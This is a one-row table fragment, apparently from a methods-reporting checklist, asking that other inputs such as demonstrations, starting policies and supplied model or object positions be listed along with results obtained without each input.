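| Other inputs | Demonstrations, starting policy, and any model or object positions supplied | Results without each input, where the method can run without it |
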